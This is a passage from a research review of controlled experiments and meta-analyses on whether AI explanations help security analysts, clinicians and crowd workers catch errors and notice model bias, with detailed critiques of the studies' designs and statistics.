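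The analysts caught 49% of frauds with the score and between 38% and 41% with the real explanations. This difference was not statistically significant, but each condition contained only about 75 frauds, so the experiment couldn't rule out that the explanations did harm.

The fixed order of the conditions is another weakness. People usually get faster with practice, so practice can't easily explain why the explanations slowed the analysts down. But practice may have affected the comparison with the placebos, which came last. One analyst reported ignoring explanations that didn't make sense, while another carefully checked them against the data. Some analysts may have checked more thoroughly than they would at work. The analysts also received no feedback, so they had little chance to learn when an explanation was useful.

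Because only three analysts took part, the results may not apply to other teams. The analysts also mostly saw payments the model was uncertain about, whereas security alerts include cases with very high scores. Still, the second experiment is the better guide to everyday work, and it gives no reason to add these attributions to a fraud score. The analysts wanted to know how a highlighted feature related to their team's past decisions and how accurate similar explanations had been.

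### Microsoft's phishing trial

A language-model agent can both sort a queue and explain its verdicts, so an experiment has to separate the effects of sorting and explaining. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) partly does this for an agent that checks emails employees have reported as possible phishing. Bono works for Microsoft, which makes the agent.

The trial involved 167 professional security analysts from outside Microsoft. Each had to classify 25 emails as malicious or not malicious, using screenshots, the email's text, lists of links and harmless versions of attachments. Bono randomly assigned the analysts to three groups:

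- The control group (52 analysts) saw the emails in random order, without any AI.
- The sorted-only group (59) saw the emails the agent considered malicious first, but didn't know that an AI had sorted them.
- The informed group (56) saw the same order, the agent's verdicts, a short rationale for each and a note on how often the agent was right.

The emails were drawn from 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, 11 of which were malicious. The agent had classified all 93 correctly, so Bono had to create errors to see how analysts would react. He reversed the verdict on some emails and attached the rationale from a similar email that had received the opposite verdict. For example, a fake Microsoft 365 message might get the rationale for a real one. Each queue contained one malicious email that the agent seemed to have classified as harmless and one harmless email that it seemed to have classified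 as malicious.

### Where the 6.5-fold gain came from

Bono reports that analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group. This figure assumes that the organisation closes every email the agent considers harmless without showing it to an analyst, as the product does. The informed analysts did review these emails in the trial, but Bono left them out of this calculation. The measure for each group is

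$$\text{malicious emails found per minute} = \frac{\text{malicious share of the queue} \times \text{share of those the analyst catches}}{\text{average minutes per email}}$$

If the agent makes no mistakes, clearing the harmless emails raises the first term, the malicious share of the queue, from about 12% to 100%. An analyst who worked as before would then find 8.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. The table compares the gain from this arithmetic alone with the reported gain in Bono's four scenarios. An "80% accurate" agent catches 80% of malicious emails, and 80% of the emails it flags are malicious.

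| Scenario | Gain expected from the malicious share alone | Reported gain | Part of the reported gain credited to verdicts and rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% malicious, error-free agent | 8.5 times | 6.5 times | 17% |
| 12% malicious, 80% accurate agent | 6.8 times | 5.0 times | 22% |
| 20% malicious, error-free agent | 5.0 times | 4.0 times | 13% |
| 20% malicious, 80% accurate agent | 4.0 times | 3.1 times | 17% |

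The reported gains are smaller than the arithmetical ones because the informed analysts spent longer on each flagged email than the control group spent on an average email. Bono compared the informed group with the sorted-only group and credited 83% of the 6.5-fold gain to sorting and clearing the queue, which left analysts with less to read. He credited the other 17% to knowing about the agent, including its verdicts and rationales.

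The measure also ignores malicious emails that never reach an analyst. Suppose one agent finds 90 of 100 malicious emails and another finds only 10, but neither flags a harmless email. Analysts would find the same number of malicious emails per minute with either agent, although the second would let 90 through. Productivity therefore can't show whether clearing the queue is safe.

The 17% doesn't measure the effect of the rationales either, because no group saw the agent's verdicts without them. The verdicts might have produced all of this gain, or the rationales might even have reduced it. The informed group saw each verdict on the main screen but had to open a separate text file to read the rationale, and Bono doesn't report how many analysts did.

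### When the agent was wrong

The artificial errors give better evidence about reliance. The table includes all the emails the analysts reviewed, including those the product would normally clear.

| Agent's verdict | What the analyst did | Informed group | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correct | Called it malicious | 88% | 82% |
| "Not malicious", correct | Called it harmless | 86% | 65% |
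| "Malicious", wrong | Called a harmless email malicious | 54% | 48% |
| "Not malicious", wrong | Called a malicious email harmless | 46% | 17% |

The control group didn't see any verdicts, so its column shows how people judged the same kinds of emails on their own. When the agent correctly passed a harmless email, the informed analysts were much less likely than the control group to raise a false alarm. But when the agent passed a malicious email, 46% of the informed analysts missed it (about 26 of 56), compared with 17% of the control group (about 9 of 52). Each analyst saw one such email.

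This is strong evidence of overreliance on "not malicious" verdicts, although the order of the emails may also have contributed. In the informed group, the wrongly passed email was always among the last 20, when analysts might have been tired or in a hurry. The sorted-only group had the same order but no verdicts, so its miss rate would help separate the two causes, but Bono compares only the other two groups.

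Bono concludes that analysts did not simply accept the agent's "malicious" verdicts, because the difference between 54% and 48% was not statistically significant. But each analyst saw only one wrongly flagged email. A rough calculation gives a 95% confidence interval from 13 percentage points fewer errors to 25 more, so considerable overreliance remains possible. Bono also points out that the informed group spent 53% more time on malicious emails. This figure is hard to interpret because the published times for malicious and harmless emails are inconsistent with the overall average.

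### Whether to clear passed emails without review

In the trial, the informed analysts still caught 54% of the malicious emails that had a "not malicious" verdict. An organisation that clears these emails unread would miss all of the malicious ones. This counts against Bono's argument that analysts gain little by reviewing such emails because they tend to agree with the verdict.

Whether that is worth the effort depends on the cost of a missed attack. Suppose the agent passes 2,000 emails and 100 of them are malicious, which matches the 5% error rate that Bono told the informed analysts to expect. Applying the percentages from the trial gives these results:

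| Illustration: 2,000 passed emails | Malicious emails missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared unread | 100 | 0 |
| Reviewed with the agent's verdict and rationale | 46 | 266 |
| Reviewed without any AI | 17 | 665 |

Reviewing the emails with the agent's output catches 54 attacks, but it means reading 2,000 emails and produces 266 false alarms, about five per attack. Reviewing them without the output catches another 29 attacks but adds 399 false alarms, about 14 per extra attack. If the agent made fewer mistakes, each extra attack caught would come with more false alarms and take more reading time. A SOC without time to review everything could have analysts check a random sample of the emails the agent passed, with its verdict hidden. The SOC could also use the sample to estimate how often the agent passes real attacks.

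Bono also reports a 77% increase in the trial's F1 score, which combines the share of malicious emails that analysts catch with the share of their alarms that are correct. This figure again assumes an error-free agent and a cleared queue. Analysts would then see only malicious emails and couldn't raise a false alarm, so part of the improvement comes from these assumptions.

With an 80% accurate agent, the F1 score rose by 48%, but analysts caught 70% of malicious emails, compared with 79% in the control group. After adjusting for the analysts' experience, Bono estimates a fall of 4 percentage points, which is not statistically significant. The trial was too small to support his conclusion that the productivity gains involve no loss of protection, and even a 4-point fall would matter to an organisation that receives thousands of phishing emails.

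The artificial errors may differ from real ones too. Bono used generic rationales that didn't obviously contradict the email. A real agent might cite a specific link or sender and misinterpret it, and that rationale could be more convincing or easier to disprove.

### Showing fewer details

A system can reduce what the analyst has to read instead of adding an explanation to everything already on the screen. Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *ContextBuddy* at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Their assistant learns from past investigations which groups of features, such as packet counts or timing, are useful for which alerts. For a new alert, it shows only the groups it predicts are relevant. The researchers trained it on simulated analysts because no records of real analysts' choices were available.

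In the user study, 13 people classified network alerts by type of attack. Only one had used an intrusion detection system before. With all the features on the screen, they were right 65.4% of the time and took 187 seconds per alert. With only the selected features, they were right 86.5% of the time and took 142 seconds.

The 21-point improvement is very different from the results with SHAP, but this experiment tested something different. In both conditions, participants saw SHAP-based evidence for and against each type of attack, and the system didn't recommend an answer. The gain therefore came from narrowing down the information, and the study doesn't show whether the explanations helped.

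The result also depends on very few alerts. The 13 participants each classified four alerts per condition, and the number of correct answers rose from 34 of 52 with all the features to 45 with the selection. Seven of the 11 additional correct answers came from false positives, harmless traffic that the underlying model had mistaken for an attack. No participant classified these correctly with all the features, and 7 did with the selection. This improvement is encouraging because analysts need to recognise false positives, but one or two unusual alerts could have produced it.

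In a third condition, participants could switch between the selected features and the full set, and accuracy fell back to 65.4%. Tiredness may have contributed, because Singh and colleagues put this condition last to keep it from influencing the others. Participants also reported that the two views sometimes suggested different answers and that they didn't know which to believe. An experienced analyst might resolve such a conflict by checking the logs. The researchers plan to test the assistant with real SOC analysts.

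### An experiment on a complete product

The largest gains for a commercial investigation agent come from a study of Dropzone AI's product by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation. *Beyond the Hype* (October 2025) reports that analysts who used the product completed simulated investigations 45% to 61% faster and with 22% to 29% higher accuracy. According to IT Brief New Zealand, the Alliance randomly assigned 148 participants with varying experience to work with or without the product and compared their answers with experts' model answers.

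Random assignment makes it likely that the product, and not a difference in skill between the groups, caused the improvement. But Dropzone AI describes the other group as working manually with the standard security tools AWS GuardDuty and Microsoft Sentinel, so the comparison combines the effects of automatic evidence gathering, the agent's conclusions and its explanations. Analysts might have done just as well with the collected logs and no explanation.

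The study covered only two scenarios, both escalated alerts. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) quotes the report as focusing on investigations where a person has to validate a malicious finding. Such cases suit an agent that is good at assembling evidence of an attack. They are a weaker test of whether analysts notice false positives, which is most of what Tier 1 analysts do. The Alliance's summary gives no results for cases where the agent was wrong.

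Dropzone AI supported the study as a corporate member of the Cloud Security Alliance. It calls the study independent, and IT Brief New Zealand reports that the company did not influence the findings. However, the press release from the Cloud Security Alliance (2025) presents the report as the work of both organisations. The Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* also lists participants' likelihood of recommending the product as one of the study's measurements.

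## Controlled experiments on noticing bias

Studies of whether explanations "help with fairness" measure whether people notice that a model is unfair, understand why, or make fairer decisions, often without separating the three. In the hiring example, an officer notices the bias from the selection rates and understands it after tracing the difference in rates to employment gaps. Decisions become fairer only if the maintainer corrects the model or recruiters override it in the right cases.

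One outcome can occur without the others. Someone can identify the group a model treats worst without knowing why the model rejects its members, and someone who calls a model unfair may still follow its recommendations.

### Fairness ratings for four kinds of explanation

In an earlier experiment, *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) asked 160 paid online crowd workers to judge predictions about whether a defendant would reoffend. Four of the five researchers worked for IBM. The predictions were based on race, age, the severity of the charge, and earlier adult and juvenile convictions. Half the participants saw predictions from a model trained on the original data, which rated African American defendants as riskier, and the other half saw predictions from a model trained on data the researchers had adjusted to remove most of this effect.

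Each participant received only one kind of explanation.

| Explanation | What the participant saw | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | Plus and minus signs showing how much weight the model gives each feature | Whole model |
| Demographic | For each feature, the share of past defendants in the same category who had the predicted outcome | Whole model |
| Counterfactual | The changes to the defendant's details that would have reversed the prediction | One prediction |
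| Case-based | The share of past defendants with the same details who had the predicted outcome | One prediction |

Participants rated the fairness of six predictions from 1 to 7. They rated the original model lower than the adjusted one, and they gave lower ratings to predictions that would have been different if only the defendant's race had changed. The gap between these predictions and the others was larger with the explanations of single predictions. The clearest contrast was between counterfactuals and influence lists, probably because the counterfactual directly stated that a defendant of another race would have received a different prediction.

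Participants responded differently to the same information. About a third considered race a fair or neutral factor for predicting crime, and they did not rate the original model as less fair than the adjusted one. People can disagree about whether a model should use race even when an explanation shows that it does. Participants who already trusted machine learning also tended to rate predictions as fairer when they saw one of the whole-model explanations.

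The counterfactuals would probably be less effective in an ordinary review. Changing only the defendant's race reversed the original model's prediction in 23 test cases, or about 2%. Dodge and colleagues included two such cases among each participant's six. A reviewer who picked six cases at random would have about a one-in-eight chance of seeing at least one. In the other cases, the counterfactual wouldn't mention race, although the model still counted race against African American defendants.

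Every participant saw an explanation, so the experiment compares kinds of explanation. It can't show whether any of them helped people notice more than they would have from the predictions alone.

### Why better comprehension can reduce trust

Companies sometimes judge an explanation by whether it makes people trust the model, but more trust in a biased model is a bad result. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) studied this problem with 818 participants, about three quarters of whom were beginners in machine learning or knew nothing about it. Each participant saw seven loan decisions by a model that used age, education, occupation, working hours and sex. The researchers varied the display that explained the decisions.

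They measured comprehension by asking participants whether the model would approve the loan, which feature mattered most and which features counted for or against approval. Participants understood displays that showed each feature's influence directly, such as LIME and SHAP charts, much better than displays from which they had to infer it. The average comprehension score was 41.2 for LIME and 23.9 for a set of graphs showing how the output would change if one feature varied. Yet participants trusted the model most when they saw these graphs.

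Across six displays, people who understood the model better trusted it slightly less (a correlation of −0.28). Perceived bias accounted for the link. Each extra point of comprehension was associated with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each extra point of perceived bias with 2.35 fewer points of trust. Multiplying the two gives about 0.63 fewer points of trust for each extra point of comprehension. Comprehension had no other significant link with trust.

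Correlations can't show what caused the loss of trust, so Kaufman and colleagues also ran three controlled comparisons. The effects below are in standard deviations.

| What the researchers changed | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added explicit values to the graphs | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Replaced the biased model with a fairer one | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| Used a busier display for the same biased model | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

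The last row is the most worrying for an ethics officer. The busier display made the biased model seem less biased and more trustworthy, while comprehension hardly changed. A supplier that chose its display by asking customers how much they trusted the model could hide the bias without intending to.

The second row also shows that people's impressions only weakly reflected the actual bias. On test data, the biased model approved loans for 24% of men and 1.4% of women, while the researchers had trained the fairer model to approve similar shares of men and women. But a difference of 0.33 standard deviations means that a random person who saw the biased model would report more bias than a random person who saw the fairer one only about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Participants saw seven individual decisions instead of the approval rates, which would have made the bias obvious.

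Participants may also have perceived some of the bias just because the list of features included sex. One question asked whether the model included "potentially discriminating factors", and some participants considered even the fairer model discriminatory because it listed sex and age. That concern is reasonable, but it differs from noticing that a model treats women worse. Like the experiment by Dodge and colleagues, this one had no group without an explanation.

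People's own interests mattered more than the displays. Participants' trust in the model was 1.26 standard deviations higher when they expected it to give them a loan, or when they expected a refusal and agreed with it. When an organisation benefits from a model, someone outside the team that uses it may therefore need to judge whether the model is fair.

### Naming the worst-off group without understanding the measures

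Dodge and Kaufman's participants had to infer bias from single decisions. A dashboard that compares groups makes bias easier to notice. Verheyden and colleagues tested whether people who used one also understood what they saw. Their tool, FairAware, checks a program that recommends job vacancies. It shows four fairness measures for each group, an overall score and short descriptions of the measures. The researchers designed it with HR specialists and an industrial partner, and a Flemish government agency helped fund the work.

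The 2026 study involved 35 HR employees and 35 job seekers. The data described 10,000 invented candidates, with biases based on interviews with HR employees. After a tutorial and a test of their understanding, participants used the dashboard for about 17 minutes and then took the test again.

In one task, participants chose an attribute and named the group that experienced the most bias. Of the 70, 42 answered correctly and 14 gave unclear answers, typically "gender" instead of "female". The remaining 14 were wrong, but only four named the wrong group, and the others mostly gave vague answers. The dashboard's main page lists the three groups with the worst scores, so the task mainly tested whether participants could read the display.

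Understanding was much weaker. The median test score rose from 39.6% to 43.2%, less than half a point out of 12.5. Participants answered the same questions twice, so even this gain may come partly from practice. But they took the first test after the tutorial, so the gain leaves out anything they learned from it.

Participants were also poor judges of their own understanding. Their self-rated understanding of the tool correlated at 0.51 with their familiarity with fairness measures, but at only 0.26 with their test scores. Familiarity did not correlate significantly with the scores. An organisation therefore shouldn't choose a reviewer only because they feel confident or have seen such measures before. It could first ask a few practical questions, such as whether a rise in the impact ratio from 0.7 to 0.9 is an improvement.

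Neither how well participants understood nor how well they felt they understood predicted whether they would name the right group. Among the measures of understanding, effort and time, only time on task was a significant predictor. Successful participants were also younger on average. Spending more time may have helped people find the answer, but careful people may also work more slowly, so the study doesn't show that telling a hurried reviewer to spend longer would improve the result.

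The dashboard did little to help people look for causes. In one task, participants had to identify other attributes that might have influenced the bias. The dashboard had a page for this, with a graph of how the attributes are connected, but only 10 of the 70 participants used it for the task. Seven participants called it the most helpful page, though only two of them had used it to answer the question. Even a correct reading of the graph wouldn't establish a cause, because line thickness shows the strength of a correlation.

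Verheyden and colleagues had no group without the dashboard, so it is unclear whether a plain table of selection rates would have worked as well. The dashboard also mostly presents fairness measures, not explanations of single outputs. The study is therefore better evidence about how people read an audit than about whether SHAP or a counterfactual improves an audit.

### Looking for bias in text classifiers

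An explanation can also show what a model ignores. *NOMATTERXAI* (Nguyen, Michels and colleagues, 2024) presents an earlier program that generates such explanations for text classifiers. The program ranks the words in a text by how much they affect the verdict, then replaces some of the least important ones with opposites, such as "Republicans" with "Democrats". It keeps a replacement only if the verdict stays the same and the model's probability changes by no more than 5 percentage points. The reader can see that the verdict would be the same whichever party the text mentioned.

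Nguyen and colleagues report that these examples helped people accurately compare the bias of different classifiers. An ethics officer does something similar when choosing between models. However, the program selects examples where a change made little difference. An officer who sees only these could miss texts where the same change reverses the classifier's decision, so the officer also needs to know how often the program tried to replace a group word and failed.

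How attributions are displayed may matter. Wang and colleagues found that gradient-based attributions detected biased hate-speech predictions considerably better when they measured only the size of a word's influence and not its direction. A program, not a person, made this comparison, but the result suggests that an officer's display could simply highlight any group word that strongly affects the verdict, whether it makes the comment seem more toxic or less.

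### When the bias works through a proxy

Noticing bias is useful only if people act on it. An earlier experiment, *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2024), measured both whether people noticed bias and what they decided. In it, 350 crowd workers judged whether loan applicants would repay on time, and some of them saw the AI's predictions without explanations. The loans were real, but the researchers added an invented gender or university to each application and trained the models to favour men.

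Some participants saw the applicant's gender, so the bias was direct. Others saw the applicant's university, which was a proxy for gender because it could be a women's college. The explanation was a bar chart of how much each feature contributed to the prediction.

Participants first judged ten applicants. The AI predicted repayment for three of the five men and two of the five women, an impact ratio of 0.67. The researchers then told everyone that the model favoured men. Some participants who saw universities also received a chart showing which colleges had mostly female students. Everyone then judged ten more applicants.

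The table shows how each change affected participants' ratings of the model's fairness (from 1 to 5) and the impact ratio of their own decisions. The proxy columns give the results for people who received both disclosures. An asterisk marks a statistically significant effect.

| What the researchers added | Direct bias: fairness rating | Direct bias: impact ratio | Proxy: fairness rating | Proxy: impact ratio |
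|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | −0.89* | −0.13* | +0.11 | −0.10* |
| Disclosure, without an explanation | −0.29 | +0.09 | −0.42* | +0.06 |
| Disclosure, for people who already had an explanation | −0.01 | +0.09 | −0.66* | +0.16* |
| Explanation and disclosure, compared with neither | −1.01* | +0.01 | −0.46* | +0.03 |

Explanations alone made participants much more likely to notice the bias when the chart listed gender, but not when it listed the university. In both cases, their decisions became less fair. With direct bias, participants followed the model more closely even though they had recognised it as unfair. Their acceptance rate for women fell by 13 percentage points, while the rate for men did not change significantly.

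Participants' comments suggest why. Without explanations, some relied on their own opinions of the colleges. With explanations, some took the chart as a reason to agree with the model and said that applicants from women's colleges "didn't go to a good college", repeating the model's bias as if it were a fact about the applicant. After the disclosure, one participant wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

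Explanations also raised accuracy, by 4 points with direct bias and 2 points with the proxy, but this gain is misleading. The researchers had deliberately given women a lower repayment rate in the data, so agreeing with a model that penalised women made the answers look more accurate. A company that tested explanations on biased records could mistake the same effect for a real improvement.

When people with explanations learned about the bias and the proxy, they noticed the unfairness and accepted more women, but much of this improvement only reversed the harm that the explanations had done. The impact ratio was just 0.03 higher for people with both an explanation and a disclosure than for people with neither (95% confidence interval about −0.04 to 0.10). Practice may also have contributed to the changes, because no comparison group judged the second ten applicants without a disclosure.

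Ethics officers most resemble the participants who received both disclosures, because they have usually measured the impact ratio and can check which features are related to gender. The table allows a rough comparison for the proxy. With both disclosures but no explanation, the fairness rating fell by 0.42 and the impact ratio rose by 0.06. With an explanation as well, the rating fell by 0.46 and the ratio rose by 0.03. The explanation seems to have added almost nothing once people knew about the bias and the proxy. The estimates come from separate analyses, so a small effect in either direction remains possible.

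Some participants who knew about the proxy couldn't remember which colleges were for women, and others recognised the bias but didn't know which applicants to accept. Participants saw one application at a time, so they couldn't compare the women with each other. If a maintainer corrects the model instead, nobody has to guess how much to adjust each decision.

Goyal and colleagues also describe two earlier experiments that separated people's opinions of a model from their decisions. Wang, Liang and Yin (2023) studied rental bids and found that explanations of a biased model led people to make less fair decisions, even after the model was taken away. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl (2022) found that people who saw a protected attribute in an explanation considered the model less fair. People who rated the model as less fair also overrode it more often, including when this made the outcome less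 fair. A recruiter who distrusts a hiring model might likewise reject a woman the model had correctly recommended.

### Clinicians with a deliberately biased AI

Crowd workers have little experience with loans, so they may accept a poor reason that a professional would reject. An earlier randomised study, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants on decisions they make at work. They saw descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

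Each clinician saw some predictions from a normal AI model and some from a deliberately biased one. For example, a biased model might predict pneumonia because the patient was 80 or older. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the clinicians to also see explanations, which highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the prediction. Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%.

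| AI model | Change in accuracy with predictions only | Change with predictions and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The biased predictions hurt performance far more than the normal ones helped it. Explanations recovered about 2.3 of the lost points, but this was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better). A useful benefit is possible, but even the upper limit would not have offset the whole loss.

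In principle, a clinician could have noticed that a highlighted area was unrelated to the suspected disease, but would still have had to infer that the model relied on the patient's age, because highlighting on an X-ray can't directly show this. The study measured correct diagnoses, not fairness between groups. It shows that professional knowledge and an image explanation did not reliably protect people from a biased AI. It doesn't show whether clinicians would have identified the bias if they had examined many predictions together.

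### How closely the participants resemble ethics officers

None of these experiments tested people whose job was to audit a model. The crowd workers in the studies by Dodge and Kaufman judged six or seven predictions and did not see results for whole groups, which an officer would normally check first. An officer can also test a suspicion on many applications at once. These studies may therefore underestimate how much an officer could learn from an explanation.

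They may also overestimate it, because the biases were easy to find. The models had at most a handful of visible features, and the displays named race or sex directly. An officer examining a model with 100 features may face several weak proxies, none of which looks suspicious alone. The results for the university proxy are more relevant to that situation than the results for gender, although the researchers had still created one strong proxy and kept the other features almost unrelated to gender.

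The participants in the loan experiment and the clinicians made decisions about individuals, so they resemble the loan officers, recruiters and doctors who use a model more than the person who audits it. Their results still matter to an ethics officer, because an organisation may rely on these users to correct a model's bias. An explanation on the recruiter's screen could lower the impact ratio even if the model stays the same, so the officer should measure the users' final decisions as well as the model's recommendations.

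The HR employees who used FairAware most resemble ethics officers, because they know how hiring works and some organisations might ask them to check a recruitment model. They did no better than the job seekers at understanding the measures or naming the worst-off group, and those with more years in HR were no more successful. Experience with hiring apparently doesn't teach people to interpret fairness measures. But these participants had only one short session with an unfamiliar tool and invented data, and their answers had no consequences. Someone who audits the same model every month might improve considerably.

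In a more direct experiment, researchers would give working ethics officers several models, some with a known hidden bias and some without, and provide explanations to only half of the officers. The researchers could count how many biased models the officers found, how many fair ones they wrongly flagged as biased, and how often they named the right cause. To test the officers' decisions as well, a maintainer would make the corrections each officer proposed and measure the corrected models on previously unused applications.

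## Pooled results across many experiments

Many of the experiments on alerts and bias were too small to detect a modest benefit from explanations. A meta-analysis can detect smaller effects because it combines the results of many experiments, but it also averages over tasks as different as identifying wild bees and predicting loan repayments.

### How a meta-analysis combines different tasks

A two-point gain in accuracy can mean a lot on one task and little on another. Researchers therefore divide the difference between two groups' average scores by the amount that individual people's scores vary. A common version, Hedges' *g*, is

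$$g = \left(1 - \frac{3}{4N-9}\right)\frac{\bar{x}_{\text{explanation}} - \bar{x}_{\text{verdict only}}}{s}$$

where the *x̄* terms are the groups' average scores, *s* is the standard deviation within the groups and *N* is the total number of participants. The factor in brackets slightly reduces the estimate for small samples.

In an invented example, people score 74% on average with only the verdict and 76% with an explanation. If the standard deviation is 15 points, *g* is about 0.13. If scores vary less, with a standard deviation of 5 points, the same two-point gain gives a *g* of 0.40.

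The researchers then average the effects, giving more weight to the more precise estimates. The meta-analyses below all assume that the true effect differs between experiments, so the average can be quite precise even if explanations help in some experiments and do harm in others.

### The small added gain from explanations

The most direct evidence comes from *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), which combined 33 studies from 27 articles. In every study, people chose between fixed options, and researchers measured how often people chose correctly.

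People who had an AI verdict and an explanation did better than people who worked without AI by 0.52 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76; 4,589 participants). They did better than people who had the verdict alone by only 0.09 standard deviations (0.01 to 0.16; 7,706 participants). If the standard deviation were 15 points, the verdict and explanation together would raise accuracy by about 8 points, and adding an explanation to a verdict would raise it by just over 1 point.

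| Studies in the comparison with the verdict alone | Added effect of the explanation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| High risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| Feature attributions | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Similar examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactuals | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

"Risk of bias" here refers to weaknesses in a study, such as unclear random assignment or selective reporting, not to unfair models. Haag rated 17 studies as low risk, 12 as raising some concerns and four as high risk. The high-risk studies reported the largest benefits, and without them the average fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. Haag also rated studies as low risk if their only problem was a missing analysis plan, so some selective reporting may remain even in that group, and the true average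 benefit could well be zero.

The differences between types of explanation were not statistically significant. Only feature attributions had a significant effect, but the estimates for the other types are too imprecise to show that attributions are better. The counterfactual group also included rules that state which features are enough to keep the verdict the same, so its result doesn't isolate the effect of counterfactuals. An earlier version with 14 papers, *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2024), found nearly the opposite order, with estimates of 0.18 for examples, 0.17 for counterfactuals and 0.06 for attributions. Neither ranking is a sound basis for a SOC to choose a type of explanation.

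Some of the measured gains may not be improvements. Haag's meta-analysis of accuracy includes the loan experiment by Goyal and colleagues, so it counts that experiment's higher scores on deliberately biased records as a success.

### How the other syntheses compare

Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues had earlier pooled results from nine articles in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022). They counted a displayed confidence score as an explanation, whereas Haag treated it as part of the verdict. Their estimate of the added effect was similar to Haag's but much less certain.

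The prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in another study would probably fall, ran from −0.59 to 0.74. With a standard deviation of 15 points, that is anything from about 9 points worse to 11 points better. An organisation therefore can't assume that its explanations will have an effect close to the average.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people and AI together did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone, but they did better than people alone. Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference, and the researchers suggested that the field pay less attention to both. This evidence is less direct than Haag's because the results with and without explanations can come from different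 experiments.

Who was better at the task mattered much more. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54. In one set of experiments, people identified 81% of birds correctly, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. For fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to ignore the AI. If so, experienced analysts should gain more from an AI verdict than beginners, but the meta-analysis didn't test this directly.

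In October 2026, the same team published an update for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). AI agents searched for the studies, read them and extracted the results from 420 papers. The overall pattern was the same, but this time the gain over people alone was significantly larger when the AI gave an explanation.

This doesn't contradict Haag, because a comparison with people working alone can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the verdict. Systems that explain their answers may also be better or do different tasks. The researchers call this analysis exploratory and did not correct for testing many factors. They checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so errors by the agents may remain. In another exploratory result relevant to SOCs, crowd workers benefited less from AI than other participants did.

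| Synthesis | Evidence | AI-assisted people compared with people alone | Explanation compared with verdict alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues, 2022 | 9 articles | +0.59 | +0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | 74 papers | +0.64 | No significant difference |
| Haag, 2026 | 27 articles | +0.52 | +0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | 420 papers | +0.53 | Not measured |

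### Checking has to be worth the effort

One account of these results is that people skip explanations when reading them costs more than it saves. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that overreliance is a choice that depends on costs and benefits. In simplified form, checking a verdict is worthwhile if

$$p \times L > c$$

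where *p* is the chance that the verdict is wrong, *L* is the loss from accepting a wrong verdict and *c* is the cost of a check that would reveal the error.

Suppose 5% of verdicts are wrong and each mistake causes an hour of extra work later. Checking then saves an average of three minutes of later work per alert, so if a check takes five minutes, accepting the verdict is quicker. An explanation that shortens the check to one minute makes checking worthwhile. An attribution that takes a minute to read but doesn't shorten the check increases the total time to six minutes.

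The researchers tested the idea with mazes. In the main experiment, 340 participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Half the participants saw only the suggestion, and the others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

In the small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to overreliance. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, it reduced overreliance and raised accuracy. Solving a maze that size takes a long time, but following a highlighted path is fairly easy. The researchers had expected an improvement in the medium mazes too, so their account doesn't predict exactly how hard a task must be before explanations help.

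Further experiments varied how hard the explanation was to use, for instance by replacing the highlighted path with a written list of turns. Overreliance fell more when the explanation was easier to use. It also fell when participants earned more money for correct answers. In a SOC, *L* can be very large for the organisation, but the analyst mostly notices *c*, because every check makes the queue longer. Managers who reward analysts only for closing alerts quickly may therefore encourage overreliance, whatever explanation they buy.

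The maze explanations exposed every mistake, an advantage that most security explanations lack. For example, the contributions for the flagged PDF would have been the same if its script had been malicious.

### An explanation has to help verify the answer

This difference is central to *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), where Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps a person verify the AI's answer. A highlighted path through a maze helps because anyone can follow it and look for walls. A list of feature contributions describes how the model reached its answer, but usually doesn't show whether the answer is right. On this view, an explanation's faithfulness to the model hardly matters for a single decision.

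As evidence, they classified the explanations in 29 tasks from published studies and noted whether people working with the AI did better than both people alone and the AI alone.

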